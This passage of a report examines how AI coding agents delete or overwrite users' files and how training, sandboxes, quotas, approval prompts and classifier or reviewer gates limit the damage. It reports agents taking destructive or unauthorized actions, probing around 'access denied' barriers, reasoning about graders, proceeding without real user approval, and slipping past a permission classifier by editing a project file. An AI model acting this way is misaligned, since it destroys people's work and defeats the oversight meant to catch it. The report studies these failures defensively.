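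The model-safety results in GPT-6 Astra's card don't include the overwrite test, so the series can't be extended to that model. OpenAI instead reports results from a test in workplace software such as email, web browsers and project-management tools. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. The overall rate of unwanted outcomes, including unauthorized purchases and leaked data, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%.

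That is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence of how agents would behave with shells and file systems. A task with a guaranteed safe route is also easier than one where the disk is full and the agent can't finish without more space.

### Written guidance on irreversible steps

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave and use the text in training. Anthropic's main document of this kind is its constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking someone a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It says Claude should be especially careful with destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. It also says that reporting a task as impossible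 within the given limits is better than getting around a safeguard.

This is sensible advice for the agent with the full disk, which could convert the part of the dataset that fits while it waits for an answer about the "cache" folder. But the advice only helps if the agent recognizes that an action is destructive. An agent that believes `$HOME` is a temporary folder would see no reason to pause before deleting it.

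OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to apply the spec using many varied examples, including lessons on what common sense looks like when a model acts as an agent. OpenAI also gives the model written instructions while it works, called a confirmation policy, on when it must stop for the user's approval. Because OpenAI trains the model to follow whatever policy it receives, the company can change the policy without retraining, and outside developers can supply their own.

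In the workplace test, GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0% with the confirmation policy, and its unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra improved much less, from 3.4% to 3.0% unwanted outcomes overall, presumably because training had already taught it most of what the policy requires. For an operator using an older model, a clear written rule may help nearly as much as switching to a new model, at least in situations the rule describes.

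### What changed between Claude models

Anthropic reports results in more detail than methods. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, it says that reckless and destructive actions were significantly less common than in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although milder cases still appeared when its own staff used the model. It describes the training only as pretraining followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to align the model's behavior with the constitution, so it's unclear which change made the difference. One plausible candidate is removing or regrading training examples that encouraged such actions, because Anthropic had earlier traced some aggressive behavior in Mythos Preview to particular examples.

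Opus 4.8 also made fewer needless refusals, roughly matching Mythos Preview, so it did not become safer simply by declining more work. Anthropic says that none of its alignment tests share their prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the test.

During training, however, Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about how a grader would assess its output, sometimes when nothing indicated that a grader was present. Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend it saw in the training, since the model may be prioritizing looking successful over being successful, though it found no resulting increase in bad behavior. Rewarding an agent for preserving files works only if the agent learns to preserve them even when no grader will check. An agent that reasons about graders could instead learn to preserve only the files a grader is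 likely to check.

Later models did not simply build on these gains, since Mythos 5 was slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview. Similarly, Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI held back a successor to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Each new model goes through new training, and changes made for other reasons can undo the carefulness an earlier version learned.

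### When a careful model asks too often

Developers can always make an agent safer in a test by rewarding it for stopping to ask for permission. But in real use, people get tired of answering, and some will switch to full-access mode.

An invented example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose a mistaken deletion is ten times as likely to do damage in full-access mode as in a sandbox, so the average damage per mistake is 1 with full access and 0.1 in a sandbox. If 10% of users choose full access, the average across all users is 0.19. Now suppose a more cautious model makes half as many mistakes but asks so often that half of its users choose full access. The average damage per mistake rises to 0.55. Even with half as many mistakes, the total is 0.275, about 45% higher than before, so users would lose more files although the model had a better avoidance score.

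Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users switch for this reason, so the effect could be much smaller. The risk explains why OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to protect users' edits "while improving autonomy". It also suggests that developers should measure needless questions as well as destructive actions. OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation when they should during computer use, and the general score was 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't show how often the models ask unnecessarily.

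Asking for permission protects files only if the agent waits for the user to answer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. Astra may have acted more freely because it suspected a simulation, a possibility the institute is still studying.

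### From edited files to a full disk

The most important open question about this remedy is whether training against one kind of data loss also protects against others. OpenAI has some encouraging evidence. It penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they arise in training, and it tested GPT-6 Astra in situations the model had not been trained on. In one test, the agent faced hacking problems that were very hard or impossible, while a nearby service outside the assignment offered an easier way to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

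In another test, built after Astra's training had finished, the agent ran into a barrier while working, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This situation is closer to a full disk, because the obstacle comes from the computer and the agent has to give up on the direct route. The test mostly covers low-stakes situations, and Astra still failed some runs, but the improvement suggests that a model can learn some general respect for limits, not just a list of forbidden actions.

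In the institute's exercises, Astra's behavior still depended heavily on explicit limits. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. An agent facing a full disk usually has no such instruction, because the user doesn't know about the colleague's folder and so can't put it off limits.

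An agent also has more to gain from deleting data when the disk is full than it does from overwriting edits in the overwrite test. It can usually work around a user's edits with some extra effort and still finish its task. But if it needs 5 GB more, it may have to give up the task to preserve the folder. Training it to merge conflicting edits gives it no practice in leaving a task unfinished.

GPT-5.6 was trained to preserve users' edits and behaved well on one test, but in use it still deleted home directories by mistake. A stronger tendency to protect files would not by itself have corrected the path it was deleting. A trained habit of printing the target before deleting it might have helped. Developers could reward that habit directly, since it shows up in the command log whether or not the files are valuable.

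## How can permissions and quotas limit the damage?

Training changes what an agent tends to do, but permission limits work even when the agent makes a mistake. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the rights its task needs. For example, an agent that redraws charts has to read one dataset and write to one folder. If it can't change anything else, a delete command that mistakenly points outside that folder fails with an error message instead of deleting files.

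The harness, the operating system, and the remote services the agent uses can all apply the principle.

### Rules on file tools and commands

The harness can check whether each path used by its own file tools is in the workspace, then allow the operation, refuse it or ask the user. This stops those tools from editing a file in the wrong folder and blocks little useful work, because most edits belong in the project. But the rules don't apply to shell commands, and Zhong and colleagues found that this gap contributed to 77 of their 290 reports.

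A setting's name can suggest more protection than the setting provides. In the forum thread *Critical incident*, a Cursor user reported that the agent had left the repository and deleted the local Documents folder. Cursor's staff replied that its External-File Protection setting limits only the tools for editing and writing files and "does not apply to terminal commands". They added that Cursor had no sandbox on Windows, so any command the agent was allowed to run could act anywhere on the disk with the user's permissions. They recommended using a container, a virtual machine or a cloud agent for cleanup scripts and other risky work.

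*Run Modes*, Cursor's current documentation, describes the setting as preventing automatic changes outside the workspace, but doesn't specify whether this now includes changes made through the terminal. Cursor does say that a separate setting, File-Deletion Protection, covers the `rm` command. Until Cursor clarifies the scope of the workspace setting, it is safer to assume that it still doesn't cover the terminal.

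Most harnesses also filter shell commands. The filter compares the text of each command with a list of patterns, then runs the command, blocks it or asks the user. In VS Code, for example, GitHub Copilot can run common read-only commands automatically but normally has to ask before running `rm`. Such a filter catches many ordinary mistakes, but it also interrupts the agent when the agent tries to delete its own temporary files.

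A filter checks only a command's text, not its effect. The line `rm -rf "$HOME"` is the same whether the variable holds a temporary folder or the user's real home directory, and a command that starts a build doesn't show what the build script will delete. Zhong and colleagues link this weakness to 52 reports. Adding more patterns doesn't remove the weakness, and Copilot's filter already has 122 rules in about 5,600 lines of code. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

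### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system stops a command, and every program it starts, from changing files outside the permitted folders. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added.

In a sandbox limited to the repository, the December 2025 cleanup command that ended in a stray `~/` could not have deleted the user's desktop files or Keychain. It could still have deleted most of the repository, which was writable and probably inside the home directory.

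Damage inside the workspace is the largest gap that a sandbox leaves. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, fewer than half of the reports of harm involved files outside the project, so even a perfect limit on writing outside it would not have prevented the harm in most of these reports. Some sandboxes also protect part of the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, so a sandboxed command can't destroy the project's history. But saving a new version in Git also writes to that folder, so it needs wider access.

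Sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's applies to shell commands, while Claude Code's file tools follow the harness's rules and some helper programs run with the user's full access. The sandbox doesn't work on Windows unless the user installs a Linux environment. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, though users can set it to exit instead. On a Mac, Codex won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits.

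Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe 41 reports of sandboxes that suited the task poorly, including some that blocked test suites, project builds or access to a GPU. Anthropic warns that Docker doesn't work inside its sandbox and that most database programs can't connect from it. When a sandbox blocks a command, harnesses usually offer to rerun it without the sandbox, which removes the protection for that command.

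### Containers, accounts and credentials

A container can enclose the whole harness, including its file tools and helper programs, so that the agent can access only the folders the user has connected to it. A virtual machine adds further isolation by running its own operating system kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort for these options as medium to high, compared with minimal or low for the command sandbox. Neither a container nor a virtual machine protects a project folder connected with write permission, because deleting a file there deletes the original.

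A separate user account is an older way to get some of the same protection. If Ana runs the agent under an account called `agent`, the system won't let it delete her photographs unless that account has permission to change the folder they are in. If the disk fills up, she can also look for files owned by `agent`, which the agent probably created. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Windows sandbox that can use dedicated accounts with few rights. Ana and the agent have to share the project folder, which is inconvenient because she may be unable to edit files the agent creates until she changes their permissions.

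None of these limits protects a remote database if the agent has a credential that allows it to delete the database. To prevent that, the service must issue a credential that works only for the resource the task requires. At PocketOS, a token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database. The agent could still have deleted the staging data unless the service also restricted which operations the token allowed.

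Vendors can limit which credentials an agent can reach when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the agent's virtual machine and issues narrower credentials for the repository. OpenAI makes a cloud environment's secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

On the user's own computer, the agent may find credentials unrelated to its task. Anthropic's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire machine by default. Users can name files and variables to hide, but the sandbox has no ready-made list, so commands can still read any token the user forgets to name. Narrow credentials also take work, because somebody has to create one for each purpose and replace it when the purpose changes. Some services don't offer permissions that are narrow enough.

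### Six harnesses and their defaults

Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses apply these layers by default. In this table, the two columns on writing cover the harness's own file tools, while the command rules and the sandbox apply to shell commands.

| Harness | Writing in the project | Writing outside it | Built-in command rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Off until the user enables it |
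| Codex | Allows | Refuses | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Off until the user enables it |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Off until the user enables it |

The harnesses relied on different protections. Cursor had the loosest rules on files and commands but ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, while Copilot had strict rules but left the sandbox off. A user who switches products can therefore lose a protection without noticing.

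Some of these defaults have changed, or the vendors describe them differently. OpenCode used to ask before accessing a path outside the project, but version 2 allows access unless the user adds a rule. OpenAI says that Codex asks for approval to edit outside the workspace, whereas the comparison lists it as refusing. OpenAI also recommends starting Codex in read-only mode when a folder isn't under version control, which is sensible because mistakes there are harder to undo. Since May 2026, Cursor has recommended a mode that combines the sandbox with an automatic reviewer.

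Sandboxes are becoming more common. GitHub (2026) announced a preview of local sandboxes for Copilot on macOS, Linux and Windows, though users or their employers still have to turn them on. The code editor Zed turned its sandbox on by default for all users in version 1.14, arguing that approving every action is tedious and that an agent without limits can do serious damage.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much work the defaults obstruct. They gave 112 one-step tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, to Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI (a command-line harness separate from Copilot in VS Code). Some of the files were outside the project. An automated user approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where possible.

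| Harness | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI completed only 55% of the tasks whose files were outside the project. Most of its failures occurred because its rules blocked those paths, although it also ran a different model from the others. Codex got a perfect score despite its sandbox, but this depended on a user who always agreed to run a command without the sandbox. The test therefore measures inconvenience and provides little evidence about safety. Restrictions would probably interfere more with longer tasks that include builds and package installations.

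### Limits on storage

Permissions determine where an agent can write, but an agent can fill a disk without leaving the folders it is allowed to use. Cursor's build cache grew to hundreds of gigabytes in a temporary folder. Anthropic and Cursor document many settings for where a sandboxed command can write, but apparently none that limit how much it can write.

A disk quota limits how much space an account, group or folder can use. The file system keeps a running total and rejects any write that would take it over the limit. Many systems offer a soft limit, which a user may exceed for a few days, and a hard limit, which nobody can exceed. Quotas can also limit the number of files, which prevents a program from using up the disk's inodes with millions of tiny files. The error often reads "disk quota exceeded" instead of "no space left on device", so the agent can tell that it has reached its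 own limit and that the machine may still have plenty of room.

If the agent runs under Ana's account and the quota covers that account, her photographs count toward the same total as the agent's build files, so the agent can make room by deleting the photographs. A quota on the agent's own folder avoids this, because deleting files elsewhere doesn't lower that folder's total. But the quota doesn't reserve any space for the agent. If other programs fill the disk before the folder reaches its limit, the agent could again make room by deleting other people's files.

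A separate volume of fixed size solves that problem too. A volume is a storage area with its own file system and free space. It can be a partition, a virtual disk in the cloud or a large file that the operating system treats as a disk. The owner has to allocate the full size at the start, because a volume that grows as the agent writes draws on the main disk, and freeing space there could still help the agent.

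| Limit | Can the agent fill the whole disk? | Can it gain space by deleting files elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Quota on the user's account | Only if the quota is larger than the free space | Yes, the user's other files |
| Quota on the agent's folder | Only if the quota is larger than the free space | Only when the whole disk is full |
| Fully allocated volume | No | No |

Containers don't necessarily limit how much disk space an agent can use. Docker can cap the space taken by a container's own files only with certain storage systems, and the cap doesn't apply to folders mounted from outside the container.

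On Linux, the ext4 file system also normally reserves 5% of a disk for the administrator account, which is 25 GB on a 500 GB disk. When the rest of the disk is full, ordinary programs get a disk-full error, but system services can still write their logs. The user can't store files in the reserved space, and the reserve doesn't protect against an agent that runs as administrator.

### A runaway job on a 20 GB volume

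Suppose Ana's 500 GB disk has 60 GB free and holds a colleague's 15 GB folder of checkpoints. The agent starts a test with a faulty log that grows by 100 MB a second. The log fills the free space in ten minutes. The test then fails, as does every other program that needs to write to the disk, including the training job that saves the checkpoints. If the agent deletes the colleague's folder, it frees 15 GB, which the log fills in another two and a half minutes.

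Now suppose Ana has set aside 20 GB of the free space as a separate volume for the agent's temporary files. The log fills the volume in 200 seconds and the test fails, but the other 40 GB remain available. Deleting the colleague's folder would raise the free space on the main disk to 55 GB, but the volume would still be full. Under the earlier decision rule, the gain from deleting the folder is now zero, so even an agent that gave the colleague's loss no weight would have no reason to delete it.

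The agent might not realise this, though. If it sees the disk-full error, searches the whole machine for large folders and deletes one without checking which volume it is on, the colleague loses the checkpoints and the test still fails. The volume therefore works best with a sandbox or container that stops the agent from deleting anything outside its folders. The volume removes the reason for the deletion, and the sandbox or container also protects against mistakes.

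Ana should also keep her project files off the volume, because otherwise deleting them would be the only way left to free space. The agent can read its inputs from another disk and copy the results back when the job is done.

### Warnings and cleanup

A warning gives the agent time to act before a write fails. The harness could check the free space before each command and add the figure to the record. It could also compare the figure with the expected size of a job. In the earlier dataset conversion example, the agent would have learned at the start that it needed 12 GB and had 3 GB.

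Warnings work less well for runaway jobs. If the harness warns the agent when Ana's volume is 80% full, the faulty log will fill the remaining 4 GB in 40 seconds. Claude Code once wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes, a rate that would fill the same space in eight seconds. A model may need longer than that to finish its current step, so the harness or the operating system should stop the job without waiting for the model.

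Cleanup is safest when it deletes only folders that the agent created. The harness can make a new folder with a unique name for each session, record its full path and direct temporary files there. When the session ends, the harness checks that no program is still using the folder, then deletes only that folder. Some products already do part of this. For example, when a Cursor user restricts reading to the workspace, sandboxed commands get a private temporary folder for the project.

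The deletion itself can still go wrong, as it did when Claude tested a cleanup script and erased a developer's home directory. A separate volume also reduces this risk, because the harness can discard the whole volume at the end of a session without building a delete command from folder names. The harness first has to identify the right volume and copy out the results.

### When limits get in the way

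The main objection is that tight limits break legitimate work and push people to turn them off. Package managers write to shared folders, and the build for one Cursor user's project, mentioned earlier, took 40 GB, twice the size of Ana's volume. Zhong and colleagues count 130 reports in which fixed rules were too loose or too strict. In one of them, a Cursor user turned off the default delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

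OpenAI faced the same pressure when it launched Codex in the cloud without internet access. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves, so OpenAI now lets them turn on internet access for individual projects. That seems reasonable, since people who can loosen one limit have less reason to abandon the rest.

Limits can start tight and still be usable if users widen them on request, since nobody then has to predict what a task will need. In Zed, an agent that requests more access has to give a reason, which appears in the approval prompt. Zed advises users to refuse a request that is too broad and tell the agent to ask for less.

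Widening a limit while a command is running is technically harder. Landlock, a Linux feature that some sandboxes use, lets a running program give up rights but not regain them, so the harness has to restart the command. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, instead pauses a program when it tries to open a file that no rule covers, and shows the user the path and the operation. The user's answer can become a rule for that path that also applies to later commands. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

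In tests on one-step tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9 and completed 99% of the tasks. Part of the drop in interruptions comes from letting the agent change project files freely, because YoloFS holds all changes until the user accepts them. Asking about paths might prevent fewer interruptions in a system that can't undo changes. Any system that expands the agent's permissions on request also depends on the user's judgment, because a user who grants every request will soon have removed all the limits.

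Ready-made profiles avoid many of those questions. Codex has one for reading only, one for writing in the workspace and one for full access. A user can base a new profile on either of the first two, for example to block files that hold passwords, and an employer can restrict which profiles its staff may choose. In its manual, OpenAI recommends starting with tight permissions and loosening them only for trusted repositories or specific workflows once the need is clear. But profiles are designed for a kind of work rather than a particular task, so the standard workspace profile lets an agent that only needs to edit one chart delete most of the project.

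The opposite approach is to give the agent wide freedom inside a disposable copy, where it can do little harm. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that operating-system sandboxes constantly interrupt agents because basic tasks, such as installing packages, need access to the host machine, whereas a container can include everything the agent needs. Docker sells container software, but the failed builds and test suites in the reports support its point. Docker's own sandbox product runs Cursor without approval prompts by default. The user's personal Cursor settings aren't available there, so some people will have to configure Cursor again.

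Copies suit source code better than large data. Copying a small repository takes seconds, but a nearly full disk has no room for a second copy of a 200 GB dataset. The user could instead give the agent read-only access to the original and a separate volume for its output, which would protect the dataset while still allowing most kinds of analysis. This wouldn't work for a task that has to change the dataset in place, such as removing faulty records, so somebody would have to decide whether to let the agent write to the real files.

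## Who should approve a risky action?

The user usually answers an approval prompt to decide whether an agent may change the real files. Another model can also make this decision. Claude Code uses a classifier model to sort proposed actions into safe and dangerous ones, and Codex uses a second agent to review the first agent's requests to leave the sandbox.

### How people answer approval prompts

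Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic at first reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so for many reasons other than danger.

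Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among command-line users, 5% have a rule that approves every shell command, and another 43% have one that approves any command starting with an interpreter such as Python. The second rule is nearly as permissive as the first, since a Python script can delete anything that `rm` can. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff, including one that always approved starting another Codex agent with its protections off.

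Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

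| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reach 50 prompts may just be the ones who click quickly.

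The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so 13.6% is probably too low for people working on their own projects, who have a much stronger reason to read a command that would delete their work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which may have helped the classifier more than it helped people who weren't reading them. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

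### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the setting that uses the classifier auto mode. An action goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that approves every Python command.
2. It allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the working directory without review.
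3. It sends most other actions, including shell commands that no rule covers, to the classifier.
4. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If the first stage wants to block the action, a second stage reasons about it at more length and makes the decision.
6. If the classifier refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of getting around the block.
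7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the user's standing instructions for the project and most of the agent's tool requests. It does not receive the agent's explanations or command output. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might use them to get the classifier to approve something. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

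Leaving out the output also removes information that could help the classifier judge an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier doesn't get the list that shows who owns job 4812. Anthropic has since partly fixed this. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and includes in the classifier's input whether there is any.

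Anthropic's current documentation lists the actions the classifier blocks by default. One is irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which would cover the colleague's "cache" folder on the full disk. Two others are deleting files from a shared temporary folder by a pattern instead of by name, and recursively deleting a variable's target when the conversation doesn't show the variable's value. That last rule might not catch the earlier `HOME` example, because the conversation shows a value for `HOME`, though not the one the new shell uses.

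A user can override many of these blocks, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. This requirement addresses the classifier's most common error in Anthropic's earlier tests, which was treating a vague remark as consent.

### Error rates on Anthropic's own data

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls, while the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. On 52 real overeager actions, the complete system missed 17%, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. The second stage therefore removes most of the needless refusals but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

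Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Those may also be hard for a classifier to spot.

In newer data from May and June 2026, Anthropic compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Another model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised careful human review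 for high-stakes infrastructure, so users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval.

### A second agent at the edge of the sandbox

Codex's auto-review covers fewer actions because it judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website or writing to another folder. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the surrounding context, the security policy and the likely effect.

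Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve, because developers can give it a fixed set of requests and count its errors.

In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, this arrangement rarely involved a person. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

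The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% were probably requests that the users should have refused. The reviewer also correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included irreversible operations. Invented cases may be easier to recognize than real ones, so this result may not mean that the reviewer is better than the classifier, which scored 83%. The 90.3% also covers only requests that reach the reviewer. If an agent deletes the user's uncommitted work inside the workspace, no request leaves the sandbox, so the reviewer never sees the deletion.

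### The independent test of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more misses than Anthropic did. They wrote 128 requests for an agent to delete old Git branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the action, how many things they seemed to cover and whether the target was a low-impact or a shared system. One asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. For each request, the researchers listed the items the user had authorized the agent to change and those it had to leave alone.

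Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in auto mode, inside containers with simulated services. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected at least one item the user had not authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 actions (81.0%).

Part of the reason was that 93 of the actions never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it removed the file's entry from the project file that listed the stored files. Auto mode treats this as ordinary editing in the working directory and allows it without review. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorized. This route was unusually easy in the simulation because the project file was the system's actual record. A real storage service keeps its records elsewhere, although some teams manage live systems through files in a project folder.

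The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorized ones.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | Auto mode | 17% of 52 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | People | 86% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Auto mode | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
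| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Auto mode | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions | Auto mode | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |

The two sets of figures for auto mode count different things, so they don't contradict each other. Ji and colleagues call an action unsafe if it touches anything outside the authorized list, however small the harm. Anthropic's 52 were serious enough for someone to refuse or report them. Ji and colleagues also deliberately put authorized and forbidden items side by side, whereas in ordinary work a similarly named item nearby often belongs to the same user. A language model labeled the actions and a person agreed with it on 44 of 50, so labeling errors can't explain much of the difference.

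Their results show a weakness that isn't visible in Anthropic's average. The classifier was better at stopping commands that deleted many things at once than commands that deleted one wrong thing. It would rarely block `git branch -d` followed by a single branch name, even when the branch belonged to someone else. A command that deletes 40 branches looks risky from its text alone, but the text of a command that deletes one branch doesn't show who owns it.

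Auto mode only slightly raised the share of requests that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%, and nearly all the gain came from restarting services. The test dates from April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added rules, including one about commands that affect other users' jobs. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the current version.

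### A 17% miss rate over 10,000 sessions

Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous overeager action in every 500 sessions. If a hundred people at a company each run five sessions a day, their agents will attempt 20 such actions over 20 working days, or 10,000 sessions. A reviewer with a 17% miss rate would let three or four through. All 20 would go through without a reviewer, and about 17 would if the employees answered prompts the way the paid testers did.

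If each miss is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* dangerous actions gets through is

1 − 0.83ⁿ

The chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 17% if the agent attempts one, 53% if it attempts four and 98% if it attempts twenty. The company has reduced its losses by about five-sixths, but it will still almost certainly have a loss within the month. If its work resembles the ambiguous requests in the independent test, where the miss rate among reviewed actions was 70%, about 14 of the 20 will get through.

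An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else that is just as dangerous. If the classifier judged each attempt independently, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through within three attempts, before the limit on consecutive refusals brought in the user. In practice, the record given to the classifier includes the agent's earlier attempts, so the classifier would probably refuse similar ones again and the real figure should be lower.

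Suppose the classifier reviews 25 harmless actions in each session. It wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, or 1,000 over the 10,000 sessions, and rightly blocks about 17 dangerous actions, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. A user asked to confirm each refusal would soon learn to overrule it, and approval fatigue would return. Sending refusals back to the agent avoids this, because after a mistaken refusal the agent usually just has to try again.

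The same arithmetic limits what a company can learn from how often its classifier refuses actions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal. Gusto takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but with 25 harmless actions per session, mistaken refusals alone would produce that figure.

### Commands that don't show their effects

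Like the command filters described earlier, all three reviewers can miss a harmful command because its text may not show its effects. If a faulty project file causes `make clean` to delete the source code, a person who sees only that command in a prompt is no more likely than a model to notice the problem.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called Caper that runs the command in an isolated container, then judges a short report of what changed. They tested it on 102 tasks in which one of the project's own tools deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

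With auto mode's usual design, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced that design with Caper and kept the same agent and reviewer model, the rate fell to 6.9%. The reviewer was an OpenAI model in both cases, so the 62.7% reflects auto mode's design, not the classifier that Anthropic ships. The researchers also chose tasks where the text doesn't reveal the danger, which makes the difference larger than it would be in ordinary work.

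The results on the harmless twins show why stricter instructions wouldn't solve the problem. In the researchers' own harness, a reviewer that read the whole conversation but not the report of effects let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, it let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. The method doesn't cover actions on remote services, such as deleting a database at a hosting company, because they can't be tried out in a local container.

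### Actions that should go to a person

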